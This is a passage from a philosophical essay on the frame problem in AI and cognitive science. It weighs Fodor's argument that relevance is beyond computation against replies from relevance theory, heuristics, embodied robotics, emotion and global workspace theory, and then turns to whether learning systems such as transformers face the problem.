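Fodor also believed that computation was the only plausible theory of how the mind works, so he did not expect a rival theory to do better. In 1983, he wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and how people form beliefs. He proposed a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", that the more global a process is, the less anyone understands it.

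The conclusion is about people, and it does not immediately follow that no machine could be generally intelligent. A machine might get the same results in some other way. But the claim that a computational process would have to work through every belief applies to machines as much as to people, and this is the part that would obstruct AGI if it were true. (Neural networks do not store beliefs as sentences, so whether the argument covers them is a further question.)

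Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it through the tea robot. The robot can safely assume that everything else has stayed the same only after it has revised every belief that its action affected. Once it has revised its beliefs about the cup and the spoon, it can find out whether any others need revising only by looking further. It ends up like R1 if it stops too early and like R1D1 if it keeps looking.

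### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

McDermott thought that the sleeping dog strategy already gave programmers an adequate answer. A program that leaves unchanged facts alone never begins a general review of its beliefs, so it needs no rule for when to end one. The program will sometimes miss a consequence, as people do. A novice chess player, for example, can see the whole board and still overlook what a move allows.

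Fodor replied that the strategy is empty until someone has decided what counts as a fact. To show this, he invented the fridgeon. A particle is a fridgeon when, and only when, Fodor's fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon.

This causes no difficulty in logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In the notation of the situation calculus, one definition is enough:

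Fridgeon(x, s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ FridgeOn(s)

The program updates the single fluent FridgeOn and can derive the fridgeon facts when needed. Fodor's objection concerns the reason for believing in inertia at all. People accept the common sense law of inertia because most things do not change when someone acts. Suppose a database holds 1,000 ordinary facts, and flipping the fridge's switch changes one of them. The law looks very safe. If the designer adds a separate fridgeon fact for each of a million particles, the same flip changes 1,000,001 facts out of 1,001,000, or 99.9 percent. The fridge is the same in both cases, so whether "most things" stay the same depends on which properties the database includes.

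Fodor's fridgeon example draws heavily on a similar puzzle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1954. Goodman defined "grue" as a word that is true of green things before some future time *t* and of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green seems to support equally well that they are all grue, which would mean that they will be blue after *t*. Everyone prefers "green", but the evidence fits both words, so the preference must come from something else. Goodman showed that induction works only with suitable predicates, and Fodor's example shows the same for inertia.

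In a working program, the programmer makes this choice. Fodor complained that programmers do so case by case and that their decisions are "unsystematic and unprincipled".

Gryz doubts that this is a separate problem. The position of an elementary particle is a legitimate property, and it changes even more often than Fodor's fridge turns on and off. People ignore such positions because they are irrelevant to nearly everything anyone does. Choosing the right properties may therefore be just another case of choosing what is relevant.

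Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, go further and give a reason for ignoring fridgeons. Nothing else follows from the fact that a particle is a fridgeon. But a person who learns that some food is refrigerated can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences of their own. People have a theory of refrigeration but not of "fridgeonization". Sperber and Wilson admit that strange concepts, such as those of astrology, can also have many consequences, but they add that cognition serves its biological function mostly through theories that are roughly true and give some control over the environment.

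This explains well why no sensible creature keeps track of fridgeons. It also suggests that, in an unfamiliar domain, we should look for properties that support many successful predictions, though it does not give a procedure for finding them.

Some AI researchers thought that little of this concerned them. Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". He had a point about the history, since the original problem was about describing the effects of actions in logic, and Fodor himself said that his version had nothing in particular to do with action. Dennett apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term, though he borrowed Hayes's name for the broader problem, "the whole pudding". He defended the wider use by arguing that a solution to the narrow problem may just move the difficulty elsewhere. Successor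 state axioms partly support his view, since a person still has to choose the fluents. The complaint is about the name, and Fodor's premises could all be true whatever the problem is called.

### Do people consider all the relevant evidence?

Sperber and Wilson mainly object to Fodor's picture of human thinking. They read him as saying that a rational process of fixing beliefs uses all the relevant evidence available, and they doubt that anyone has ever thought this way.

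Sperber and Wilson imagine someone planning a dinner for Granny. The host chooses osso buco, a veal dish, after remembering that Granny likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for osso buco, and has complained about always getting kedgeree. These reasons are sensible, but over many years the host has learned far more about Granny's tastes, including that she once said it was impossible to find good veal any more, and none of that came to mind. Sperber and Wilson also ask why only evidence in the host's own memory should count, since Grandpa knows what Granny ate this week and libraries are full of evidence about veal.

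In *So how does the mind work*, Steven Pinker argues that Fodor wrongly models one person's common sense on what a whole scientific community has achieved over millennia. If everyday reasoning is much more modest than that, computational models may be able to explain it fully. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a dissertation, similarly rejects both the claim that people consider everything relevant and the claim that they ought to.

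All three deny the first premise in its strong form. Sperber and Wilson also offer an account of what people do instead. They define relevance by weighing a benefit against a cost. The benefit is the effect of a piece of information on a person's beliefs, and the cost is the mental effort of processing it. Suppose someone has a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000, and receives one of these messages:

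- You have won $500.
- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- Exactly one of these two statements is true: you did not win $500; 49 is not the square root of 2207.

The message that announces the $500 is the most relevant. The list of possible prizes has less effect on the person's beliefs because it leaves the amount uncertain. The message about the square root is logically equivalent to the plain announcement, since the square root of 2207 is not 49, but it takes much more effort to understand.

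A mind cannot calculate this balance for everything it might think about, because the calculation would take more effort than it could save. Sperber and Wilson propose that people start with whatever takes the least effort. They notice a sudden noise before a constant one, and the sight of a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes. This works because evolution and learning have tended to make useful information easier to notice and recall.

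Sperber and Wilson answer Hamlet's problem in the same way. A person usually has several lines of thought competing for attention. A line of thought gets more effort while it is still changing the person's beliefs, and eventually loses out once it stops. The mind never has to establish that it has considered every relevant fact. Sperber and Wilson accept that such a system will give up some promising ideas too early. A person who thinks this way would have very little chance of making a scientific discovery alone, which they consider realistic.

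If people never consider all the relevant evidence, a machine can match them without doing so either. This removes much of the force of Fodor's argument, but it does not explain why the few things that come to mind are so often useful. The host who thought of Italian food could have thought of tax law or the date of Granny's last haircut. Sperber and Wilson rely here on the way memory groups related information, but they acknowledge that they have no theory of memory of their own.

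### Heuristics and Fodor's rejoinder

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer without a full search. Samuels describes one called Take-the-Best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied. A person using it to judge which of two cities is larger decides by the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as only one being a capital, and ignores everything else.

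Chow reports that Samuels and Peter Carruthers both use heuristics to argue against Fodor's premise that a computational process would have to work through the whole system of beliefs. They agree that an encapsulated system is fast because it has little to search, but argue that a system with access to every belief can also be fast if it looks at only a few. Fodor had called working through all of them the only guaranteed way to compute a global property, and Samuels answers that people have no such guarantee.

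Search engines show that the general point is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of searching for "banana" and "mandolin". An index finds every page that contains both words, out of billions, in a fraction of a second, without reading the other pages during the search. Carruthers's *On Fodor's Problem* sketches how a mind might achieve comparable flexibility. In his proposal, sentences of natural language combine the results of separate modules, a further system generates suppositions, and people evaluate these with principles they already use to judge what others tell them. He argues that every part of this could run with a manageable amount of computation.

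Fodor had two replies. In 2000, he argued that a mind with many heuristics has to decide which one to use, which raises the relevance problem again. If it uses another heuristic to decide, it has to choose that one too, and so on without end. Chow thinks the regress can be avoided. A few superficial features of a situation could trigger a heuristic automatically, or the heuristic could be built into the mind, so no decision would be needed. Sometimes the wrong heuristic would run, but people do make mistakes of that kind.

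Fodor replied in 2008 that heuristics presuppose the judgements of relevance they are supposed to replace. The sleeping dog strategy, for example, depends on telling situations apart, which requires already knowing which features of a situation matter. (Dreyfus had a similar worry about a regress of contexts.) Chow again answers that a small set of cues might be enough to identify the situation. But he thinks Fodor's reply is partly right, and he states that part better than Fodor did.

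Speed alone is easy to get. A system that considered only the top three items on its grocery list, whatever the task, would never get bogged down, but it would be useless for anything except shopping. An explanation of human thinking therefore has to show why a heuristic picks out helpful information, as well as why it is fast. With the search engine, the person who types in the words has already decided that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up together. Similarly, in many successful AI programs, the programmers worked out what was relevant to the task and then wrote heuristics to match.

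Chow makes a similar criticism of "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for stopping at the first option that is good enough. Saying that people satisfice does not explain how they set the standard or recognize that an option meets it. Chow thinks Gigerenzer's heuristics suit only a small part of what people do, mainly choosing between two options they do not know well.

The heuristics reply is therefore right that a computational process can draw on any of its beliefs without examining all of them. Fodor needs the opposite premise to prove that computation cannot explain how people decide what to believe, so his proof fails. His rejoinder does not restore the proof, but it does establish that somebody, or something, has to supply the good judgement the heuristic relies on.

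### What is left of the problem

Samuels, in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010), argues that critics have treated several different problems as one. Some arise only if people have implausibly great mental powers. Others depend on commitments that defenders of the computational theory need not accept. Samuels regards the rest as real, but as difficult research questions for any theory of the mind rather than objections to the computational theory in particular.

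Chow divides the field more finely, into six problems, including the original one in logic. Three of them matter most to the dispute with Fodor: how a system limits the amount of information it considers, how it manages to consider mostly what is relevant, and how it organizes its knowledge so that the right information is accessible at the right time.

Chow thinks people solve the problem of too much computation with heuristics, which work because people's knowledge is well organized. He compares this to looking for a Sherlock Holmes novel in a bookcase with hundreds of books. If the books are arranged by author, the searcher goes to where Doyle should be. If they are arranged by genre, the searcher passes over *Pride and Prejudice*, sees *Murder on the Orient Express*, and knows that Holmes is probably close by. If the books are in no order, every method is slow unless the searcher is lucky.

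Chow also claims that people do not solve the problem of accuracy, because only a review of everything a person believes could guarantee that nothing relevant is missing. This argument is weaker, because he defines the problem as considering mostly what is relevant, which does not require considering everything relevant. The host planning Granny's dinner forgot her remark about veal, but everything the host did think of was relevant. People seem to do this quite well, so their success needs an explanation. Chow's answer would have to be that their knowledge is well organized, and he says that how people achieve this is still unknown. He suggests that the mind may keep something like a network of linked files, but he calls this only a gesture toward a solution.

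The surviving problem is thus much closer to Dennett's than to Fodor's. Dennett asked how to represent knowledge so that an agent can use it in time, and he doubted that the logics of the 1980s would help explain how people do it. He called a mechanism that works but has no counterpart in living things a "cognitive wheel", because no animal visible to the naked eye has wheels. He suspected that every existing proposal for solving the frame problem was a cognitive wheel. That would be a serious defect in a theory of human thought, but it matters much less for building AGI, since a machine could organize its knowledge in a way no brain does and still find the fact about the bomb in time.

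## Do living minds avoid the problem through bodies, needs or consciousness?

Some philosophers doubt that people and animals find what matters by searching stored knowledge, however well organized it is. The best known is Hubert Dreyfus, who first assessed AI research in 1963. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Minsky expected a few million facts about everyday objects to give computers common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was getting a program to identify which facts were relevant in a given situation, rather than storing them, and he argued that adding more facts could not solve this.

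### The regress of contexts

*Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that looks for eyes in a picture. Two dots are eyes only if they are on a face, so the program has to recognize the face by telling shape and hair apart from shadows and highlights. These features matter only in a setting where faces are likely, such as a home. The program then has to recognize the setting as a social scene rather than a study of the weather, or it will analyze the clouds instead of the people. It can recognize each context only by features that a broader context marks as relevant.

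Minsky's frames have the same difficulty. A frame for birthday parties lists what usually matters at one, but the program still needs some way to tell that it is at a birthday party. If it uses another frame for that, it has to select that frame too. Ransom points out in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* that even a finite regress is a problem if working through the contexts takes too long.

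Wheeler traces the regress to the assumption that each stored item is neutral about context, so something else has to determine when it applies. If that is another neutral item, something else has to determine when that item applies too. The argument is therefore a problem for programs that recognize every context by applying a rule, but less clearly for an image network, which learns to respond to faces without any rules about homes or weather.

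### Skilled people in familiar places

Dreyfus took his alternative from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, two twentieth-century philosophers who described how the world appears to someone busy doing something. Heidegger observed that people hear a motorcycle or a woodpecker, and that hearing a "pure noise" takes an artificial frame of mind. On this view, what people perceive already matters to them in some way. They do not have to interpret meaningless data first, so the regress never starts.

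In Dreyfus's example, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but pays attention to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher takes for granted, without using a frame axiom, that writing on the board does not affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". Experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, just as a city looks different to someone who has learned to find their way around it. The teacher responds to a change only if similar changes have mattered before, and treats everything else as unchanged unless familiarity with the room suggests that it needs checking.

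Dreyfus acknowledges that the problem returns when the context changes. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, past performance, jockey and competition. But the outcome may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner, and experienced bettors can see that such a fact matters when they come across it. Dreyfus had earlier found this ability baffling, and Fodor cited him in arguing that nobody knew how to compute such things. In 2007, Dreyfus answered that situations that were relevant in the past stay at the edge of a person's attention and can draw the person away from the present situation.

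This describes the experience of skilled activity well, but not the processing behind it. A bettor who sees at once that the jockey's quarrel matters is not aware of any search. People are also unaware of the processing that produces the Müller-Lyer illusion, but their brains still do it. The person may never face the frame problem because the brain has already solved it. Wheeler similarly argues that cognitive scientists have no reason to give up their approach for Dreyfus's until someone shows how a system made of ordinary physical parts could find itself in a context that already has meaning.

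### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed one mechanism for avoiding the problem in 1986. His robots kept checking their sensors, while other researchers' robots planned their movements using an internal description of their surroundings. Brooks's principle was that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Such a robot keeps no record of the spoon's location that could go out of date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical frame problem does not come up in the daily work of researchers who build robots this way. But the method is limited to what the robot can sense, and the tea robot's spoon may be behind a cupboard door.

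Dreyfus considered Brooks's approach an important advance but wrote that the robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. Like ants, they respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings and do not learn. He said the same of Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block comes near the player, a rule makes the player kick it. Agre and Chapman had already decided what could be relevant.

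Wheeler explains what is missing by dividing the frame problem in two. The problem *within* a context is how a machine can act appropriately and fluently in a given kind of situation. The problem *between* contexts is how it can adapt when there is no fixed list of situations it might face. Ransom gives the example of a woman with no milk in her fridge. Whether this matters depends on whether she is at the supermarket, has money with her, or is about to go on holiday. If an earthquake starts while she is in the supermarket, the milk stops mattering, and she needs more than skill at shopping to recognise that.

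Wheeler's main example of success within a context is Barbara Webb's robot model of how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the male, and she moves toward that side. A nerve cell connected to each ear links the vibration to her movements, and its activity dies away at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song. A sound with another rhythm doesn't produce the right movements, so the cricket never has to take in all the sounds around her and then decide which is relevant.

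Wheeler argues, against Dreyfus, that such mechanisms can use internal representations. His example is a robot that steers toward a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it builds a temporary map of directions to avoid, measured from its own position, and uses the map to choose its next movement. It never records an object's shape or absolute position. The map is a representation, but it makes sense only for this task, so the robot needs no further rule for deciding when the map is relevant. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* defends representations more strongly, arguing that higher thinking requires them even though they give rise to the frame problem. It proposes that the mind creates them afresh through a continual exchange between working memory, long-term memory and input from outside.

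Evolution gave the cricket built-in heuristics, much as a programmer gives them to a program, and the same limit applies. Wheeler admits that he can't see how any collection of special-purpose mechanisms would solve the problem between contexts. For that he looks to "continuous reciprocal causation", in which the parts of a system continually change one another's roles. His example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network in which simulated cells release a virtual gas that spreads and alters how other cells respond, so that a small network can keep reorganizing itself. GasNets have controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler calls the evidence "far from decisive", and it may be weaker than that suggests. The experimenters chose those tasks in advance, so success at them is not evidence that a network can adapt to a context nobody planned for.

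### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus preferred a mechanism proposed by Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they moved around. Freeman's model of how a rabbit learns a smell works roughly as follows:

1. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds a carrot. Connections grow stronger between cells that were active together in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. How much they strengthen depends on how well the carrot satisfied the rabbit's need.
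2. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb becomes active. The activity then settles toward a stable pattern, called an attractor, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts.
3. The pattern reflects the rabbit's past experience with carrots and prepares it to eat this one or carry it off. The smell has done its job by selecting the pattern, and the brain does not go on to build a description of the carrot.
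4. If the action goes badly, the activity jumps to another attractor, and the rabbit tries something else.

In Freeman's model, every experience adjusts the whole memory. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the other smells shift slightly, with no separate step of deciding what to revise. The sleeping dog strategy is the reverse, because a program using it still has to find out which of its other facts need revising. The rabbit's set of attractors also collapses and forms again with each sniff, and Dreyfus thinks this is how an animal avoids getting stuck in one context.

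Wheeler accepts that Freeman's model is a plausible case of continuous reciprocal causation, but the model has gaps. Freeman does not claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor. Dreyfus thinks the model needs to be supplemented with temporal difference learning, in which a system learns to predict its eventual reward and changes course when the prediction suddenly drops. Without something like this, the model does not explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot. The evidence also comes from rabbits responding to smells and other sensations, which is very different from a bettor realizing that a quarrel will affect a race. Dreyfus suggests only that similar brain activity "might well be correlated" with such shifts of attention.

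Freeman programmed his model on a digital computer, and temporal difference learning is a standard method in AI. Dreyfus's argument is therefore against programs that store facts as symbols, and it doesn't rule out success by other machines. He was pessimistic about machines for a different reason, which is that what people find significant depends on their needs, their size, the way they move and the culture they grew up in. To act intelligently in the human world, a machine would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

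This conclusion assumes that a machine can learn what matters to people only if the same things matter to the machine, which seems too strong. A vet learns what matters to a rabbit without sharing its needs. Dreyfus was also writing before any system had learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, which contains much information about what people need and care about.

### Emotions

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions are nature's solution to the frame problem. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* explains and extends the idea. A perceptual module is fast because it can use only a little information. De Sousa thought emotions "temporarily mimic the informational encapsulation of perception". A frightened person can in principle think about anything, but for the moment thinks about little except the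 danger.

People are born with some basic emotional responses and learn to apply them through what de Sousa calls paradigm scenarios, each of which links a type of situation to a normal response. Children learn these scenarios from daily life, and later from stories and art. Seager gives the example of a red warning light on an aircraft's instrument panel, which can instantly terrify a pilot even though nobody is born afraid of red lights. Seager adds that emotions make things *look* dangerous, attractive or unfair, as if value were a property like colour. These appearances are useful because they correspond to affordances, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature, for good or ill.

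Seager likes that the theory also accounts for mistakes. He describes a man who cleaned fuel tankers and was filling one with water to force out the flammable vapour. It was too dark to see the water level, so the man lit a cigarette lighter. He had failed to make a very short inference. If people relied on inference to find what is relevant, we would expect them to slip up mainly on long, complicated chains of reasoning, and Seager thinks they mostly don't.

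Some of the best evidence for a link between emotion and practical judgement comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's patients, whom Ransom discusses. They had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They could still reason about how to reach a goal, but they made strikingly bad decisions about their own lives and sometimes couldn't decide at all. Damasio proposes that feelings normally mark options as good or bad, so that people can drop some before they deliberate.

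Ransom accepts that emotions probably help within a context but denies that they help between contexts, because how people feel about a thing depends on the context. A knife is useful to someone making supper and frightening in an attacker's hand. Charles Darwin noticed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards usually are. Ransom argues that if the right feeling depends on the context, something else has to identify the context first. She allows that a rabbit may run from a hawk whatever it was doing before, but says that humans face few things that call for the same response every time. She also points out that the frame problem concerns both belief and action, while discussions of emotion have often covered only action.

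Her objection works against the claim that emotions solve the whole problem. A paradigm scenario includes a type of situation, and the pilot has to recognize the light as a warning before it can be frightening. But the recognition and the fear need not be separate stages, because training may have linked the whole cockpit scene directly to fear. In that case, learning contributes most of the solution, while emotion makes the response fast and gives it priority over everything else. Seager admits that nobody can yet say how the brain does this.

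### The global workspace

Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed another mechanism in 2005. They addressed Fodor's version of the frame problem with global workspace theory, which Baars had developed to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that run in parallel and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's message to all the specialists, they respond, and the competition starts again.

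Suppose the tea robot worked like this and its workspace broadcast a plan to lift the cup. A specialist process for containers would predict that the spoon will move too, while one for dates would not respond. Dennett's R2D1 had to list each irrelevant consequence, but here no central process ever considers the date. Shanahan and Baars argue that Fodor's problem looks hopeless partly because he pictures a single process checking possibilities one at a time. They pay special attention to analogy, since a helpful comparison can come from any subject.

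The total amount of work may still be very large, because every specialist has to check every broadcast, but running the checks in parallel keeps them from delaying the main line of thought. The architecture does not explain why the specialists respond to the right things, or how the competition favours the most useful message over the strongest one. Replacing one large judgement of relevance with many small ones is real progress, but evolution, learning or a designer still has to get the small ones right.

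In Baars's theory, a message becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. Shanahan and Baars therefore suggest, tentatively, that consciousness and a solution to the frame problem go together in the brain. Their solution itself relies only on the competition and the broadcast. A program with the same architecture would get the same help from it whether or not it experienced anything, so the proposal gives no reason to think that AGI would have to be conscious. (Someone who believes that global broadcast is all there is to consciousness would have to say that such a program *is* conscious, but as a result of its design and not as an extra ingredient.)

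### Is relevance beyond computation?

All the mechanisms so far could in principle run on a computer. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully do what is needed, while every living thing can, including bacteria. "Relevance realization" is their name for this ability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms live in a "large world". Clues are scarce and ambiguous, and there is no definite list of features that might matter.
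2. Algorithms exist in a "small world", in which someone has fixed the symbols and operations beforehand and every problem is well defined.
3. Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, they have to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem, which means picking out what is relevant.
4. An algorithm cannot do this. It would have to search for the right limits to its search, and that new search would need limits too, and so on without end.
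5. Organisms do it all the time, so what they are doing is not computation.

The description of the large world is hard to dispute. The claim about small worlds is more doubtful, because a fixed set of symbols and operations does not determine the range of situations a program can deal with. People use the 26 letters of English to write about things nobody had thought of when the alphabet took shape. A program that controls a robot in a kitchen receives only numbers from its camera, just as a person's brain receives only nerve signals from the eyes, but the kitchen is as open-ended for the robot as for the person.

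Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the program still processes those numbers within a frame that a programmer supplied. They say this even of systems that learn without labelled examples, though they concede that the frame is then "indirect and implicit". But a looser notion of a frame rules out less. GPT-6 Astra has done well on ARC-AGI-3, where nobody tells the system its goal. People who try the test's environments also have to work out what matters in them, and nobody concludes that these people are not realizing relevance, even though one could call the environments small worlds because designers fixed the rules of each one.

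The claim that situations need framing before rules can apply seems right, and it matches Chow's point that a heuristic works only if something has made it pick out helpful information. The regress is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that an agent cannot choose every frame by searching for one, but a program does not have to choose its frames that way. The bacterium in Jaeger and colleagues' own example swims toward nutrients and away from toxins by varying how often it turns. They call this an evolved habit, which arose by trial and error over countless generations and requires no awareness. Natural selection built a mechanism that responds to the right things, so the bacterium never enters the regress. Nothing in the argument rules out training a machine to have such a mechanism.

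Jaeger and colleagues also think machines are different because they don't make and repair themselves as living cells do. A cell's enzymes, for example, speed up reactions that help to produce more enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, so some things are good or bad for the cell regardless of what anyone else wants. They believe that all of an organism's goals grow out of this need to keep itself going. A machine gets its goals from outside, and nothing is good or bad for the machine itself. They conclude that an algorithm does not even encounter the problem of relevance, because it wants nothing and so nothing is relevant to it.

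This confuses where a goal comes from with how a system works out what affects that goal. The tea robot's goal comes from its owner, but the spoon is still relevant to that goal, and the robot can notice it or miss it. The need to stay alive may explain why a bacterium has a goal, but not how it tells sugar from poison. On that second question, Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms play different strategies against one another and keep adjusting their goals and actions to the results. They grant that an algorithm can imitate this process but hold that the imitation will always be incomplete.

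Jaeger and colleagues base the claim of incompleteness partly on an analogy with Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They also draw on Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who argued that no computable model can fully capture a system whose parts produce one another in a closed cycle. They say that Rosen showed this rigorously, but they also call it a conjecture and write "if true" when drawing consequences from it. Rosen's proof is disputed. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho examined it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2006 and concluded that it was wrong, partly because Rosen had not properly defined some of its central notions. Aloisius Louie defended Rosen in the same journal in 2007.

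Even if Rosen was right, it would matter little for AGI. Computers can prove theorems despite Gödel's theorem, and a machine could likewise lack some of an organism's abilities and still match people at every task in a definition of AGI. The argument by Jaeger and colleagues supports only the claim that algorithms that think and act like human beings would not be complete copies of living things. It does not support their stronger claim that the hope of such algorithms is a "pipe dream".

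### Miracchi's updated problem

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, also denies that mental processes are computations, yet she is optimistic that artificial agents will solve the frame problem. She defines the problem broadly, as that of designing a machine that uses information well enough to be competent at the kinds of tasks intelligent agents reliably perform. In her view, researchers got stuck because they assumed computationalism, the theory that mental processes are computations of a certain kind. On that assumption, they have to design internal symbols whose formal properties mirror their meanings so closely that the machine behaves as if it were responding to the meanings.

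Miracchi illustrates the difficulty with the rule of etiquette that someone who goes to dinner at a colleague's home should bring a gift. The colleague may give the invitation by email or in conversation, in any number of wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. In other circumstances, the same words or objects are not an invitation or a gift. A colleague who is also a close friend may be asking for advice on a draft invitation, and a guest may arrive with a bottle of wine bought on the way and intend to take it home. No physical feature is common to all invitations or all gifts, so Miracchi concludes that no formal procedure from inputs to outputs could amount to following the rule.

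Miracchi compares intelligence to the way a body regulates its temperature. Many mechanisms contribute, and when one fails, another usually compensates. Temperature regulation depends entirely on how these mechanisms work together in a particular body and environment, so it is not identical to any one of them. Computation may contribute to intelligence in the same way. Miracchi therefore updates the frame problem to the question of how to organize a system's computing, body and surroundings so that the whole responds to what is relevant. She wants researchers to describe the machinery in technical terms and the behaviour in ordinary mental terms, and then test how changes in one affect the other. She would begin with simple robots and gradually make them more capable. She and two colleagues have applied the method to six examples from research on legged robots.

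Miracchi thinks researchers should take seriously the possibility that consciousness is part of what has to be explained. She says there is no evidence that anyone can perform a difficult yoga pose unconsciously, and that people doing one are keenly aware of where their weight is. This is weak support, because people are conscious during almost everything difficult they do. The example therefore cannot show whether awareness helps them balance or only accompanies it.

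Miracchi's dinner example was more persuasive in 2020 than it is now. Invitations have no physical feature in common, but a formal procedure does not need one, because it can combine many weak clues. Language models are formal procedures, and given the rest of the conversation, they can usually tell an invitation from a request for help wording one. Miracchi could call this mimicry, since she expected formal systems to imitate sensitivity to meaning in specialized and tightly controlled conditions, but ordinary conversation is not specialized or tightly controlled.

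## Does a system that learns still face the frame problem?

All three frame problems arose from work on systems that store knowledge as a database of sentences, which an action can make outdated. Language models have no such database, so each problem must be restated before we can judge whether a learning system faces it.

### Tracking change without axioms

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Each move puts a disc on one of 64 squares, turns over some of the opponent's discs and leaves all the other squares as they were. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how researchers could work out what was on each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that it encoded a different disc on one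 square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had evidently learned which squares a move changes and which it leaves alone.

No designer had to write frame axioms for Othello-GPT, but nothing guarantees that it tracks the board correctly. A program with a successor state axiom can prove that a square is unchanged. Othello-GPT instead relies, according to later research that Millière and Buckner cite, on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually produce the right answer.

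Networks can learn more systematic methods. Millière and Buckner report an experiment that trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another. If a = 5, b = a and c = b, for example, then c is 5. Early in training, the transformer used shallow rules tied to particular content, but it later developed a general method for following such chains, whatever the variables and values. McCarthy and Hayes had compared actions to assignments of this kind, which the transformer learned to track from examples alone.

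A language model reading a story also differs from a database in that it doesn't have to decide which stored facts to revise. Suppose the story begins with a spoon in a cup in the cupboard, and then the robot puts the cup in the sink. Both sentences stay in the model's context, the text it has in front of it. The model has to work out where the spoon is when that affects the next word, and the outdated sentence can still mislead it.

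### Inertia in networks

Transformers have a feature that looks a lot like the common sense law of inertia. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

x′ = x + F(x)

Here x is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and F(x) is the layer's contribution. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this "residual connection" for image networks in 2015. Suppose two of the numbers stand for an object's colour and location and have the values 0.9 and 0.2. A layer that contributes 0 and 0.6 leaves the colour at 0.9 and changes the location to 0.8, and nothing has to copy the colour. (In real networks, a property often corresponds to a combination of many numbers.)

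The resemblance is partly misleading because layers are steps in processing the text, not moments in the kitchen. A residual connection preserves what the network has computed about the object so far, but that is no reason to think the object stays blue when someone moves it.

Learned world models come closer to what the logicians wanted. A world model in this sense is a network that takes the current state *s* of an environment and an action *a*, and predicts the next state. Developers often train it to predict only the difference:

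s′ = s + g(s, a)

Some designs also penalize change. For example, training might minimize the prediction error plus 0.001 for every variable that changes. A model with an error of 0.020 that changes three variables then has a total penalty of 0.023. A slightly more accurate model with an error of 0.015 that changes 40 variables has a total of 0.055, so training favors the first model. In 2021, Christian Gumbsch, Martin Butz and Georg Martius built a network called GateL0RD with a penalty on changes to its internal state. They found that it matched or beat standard networks with memory on a range of prediction and control tasks.

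Such a penalty closely resembles McCarthy's circumscription, and by itself it would fail on the Yale shooting problem for the same reason. The gun becoming unloaded counts as one change, and so does Fred dying, so the two outcomes tie. But a trained model can break the tie because in its data, guns that nobody touches stay loaded. If the data include guns that people left in drawers for years, the model can learn that exception too.

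Training also makes many of the choices that Fodor accused programmers of making without any principle, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties the network will represent. If the network had a separate variable for whether each particle is a fridgeon, all of these variables would change whenever the fridge came on, which would incur an enormous penalty and improve no useful prediction. Training therefore favours variables that rarely change and that help with prediction, but only with the kinds of prediction that come up in training. This limit also matters for the epistemological problem.

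### How attention weighs the context

In a transformer, the closest equivalent of the computational frame problem is the amount of computation used to process text that is irrelevant to the next word.

For every token (a word or word fragment), the attention mechanism computes three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

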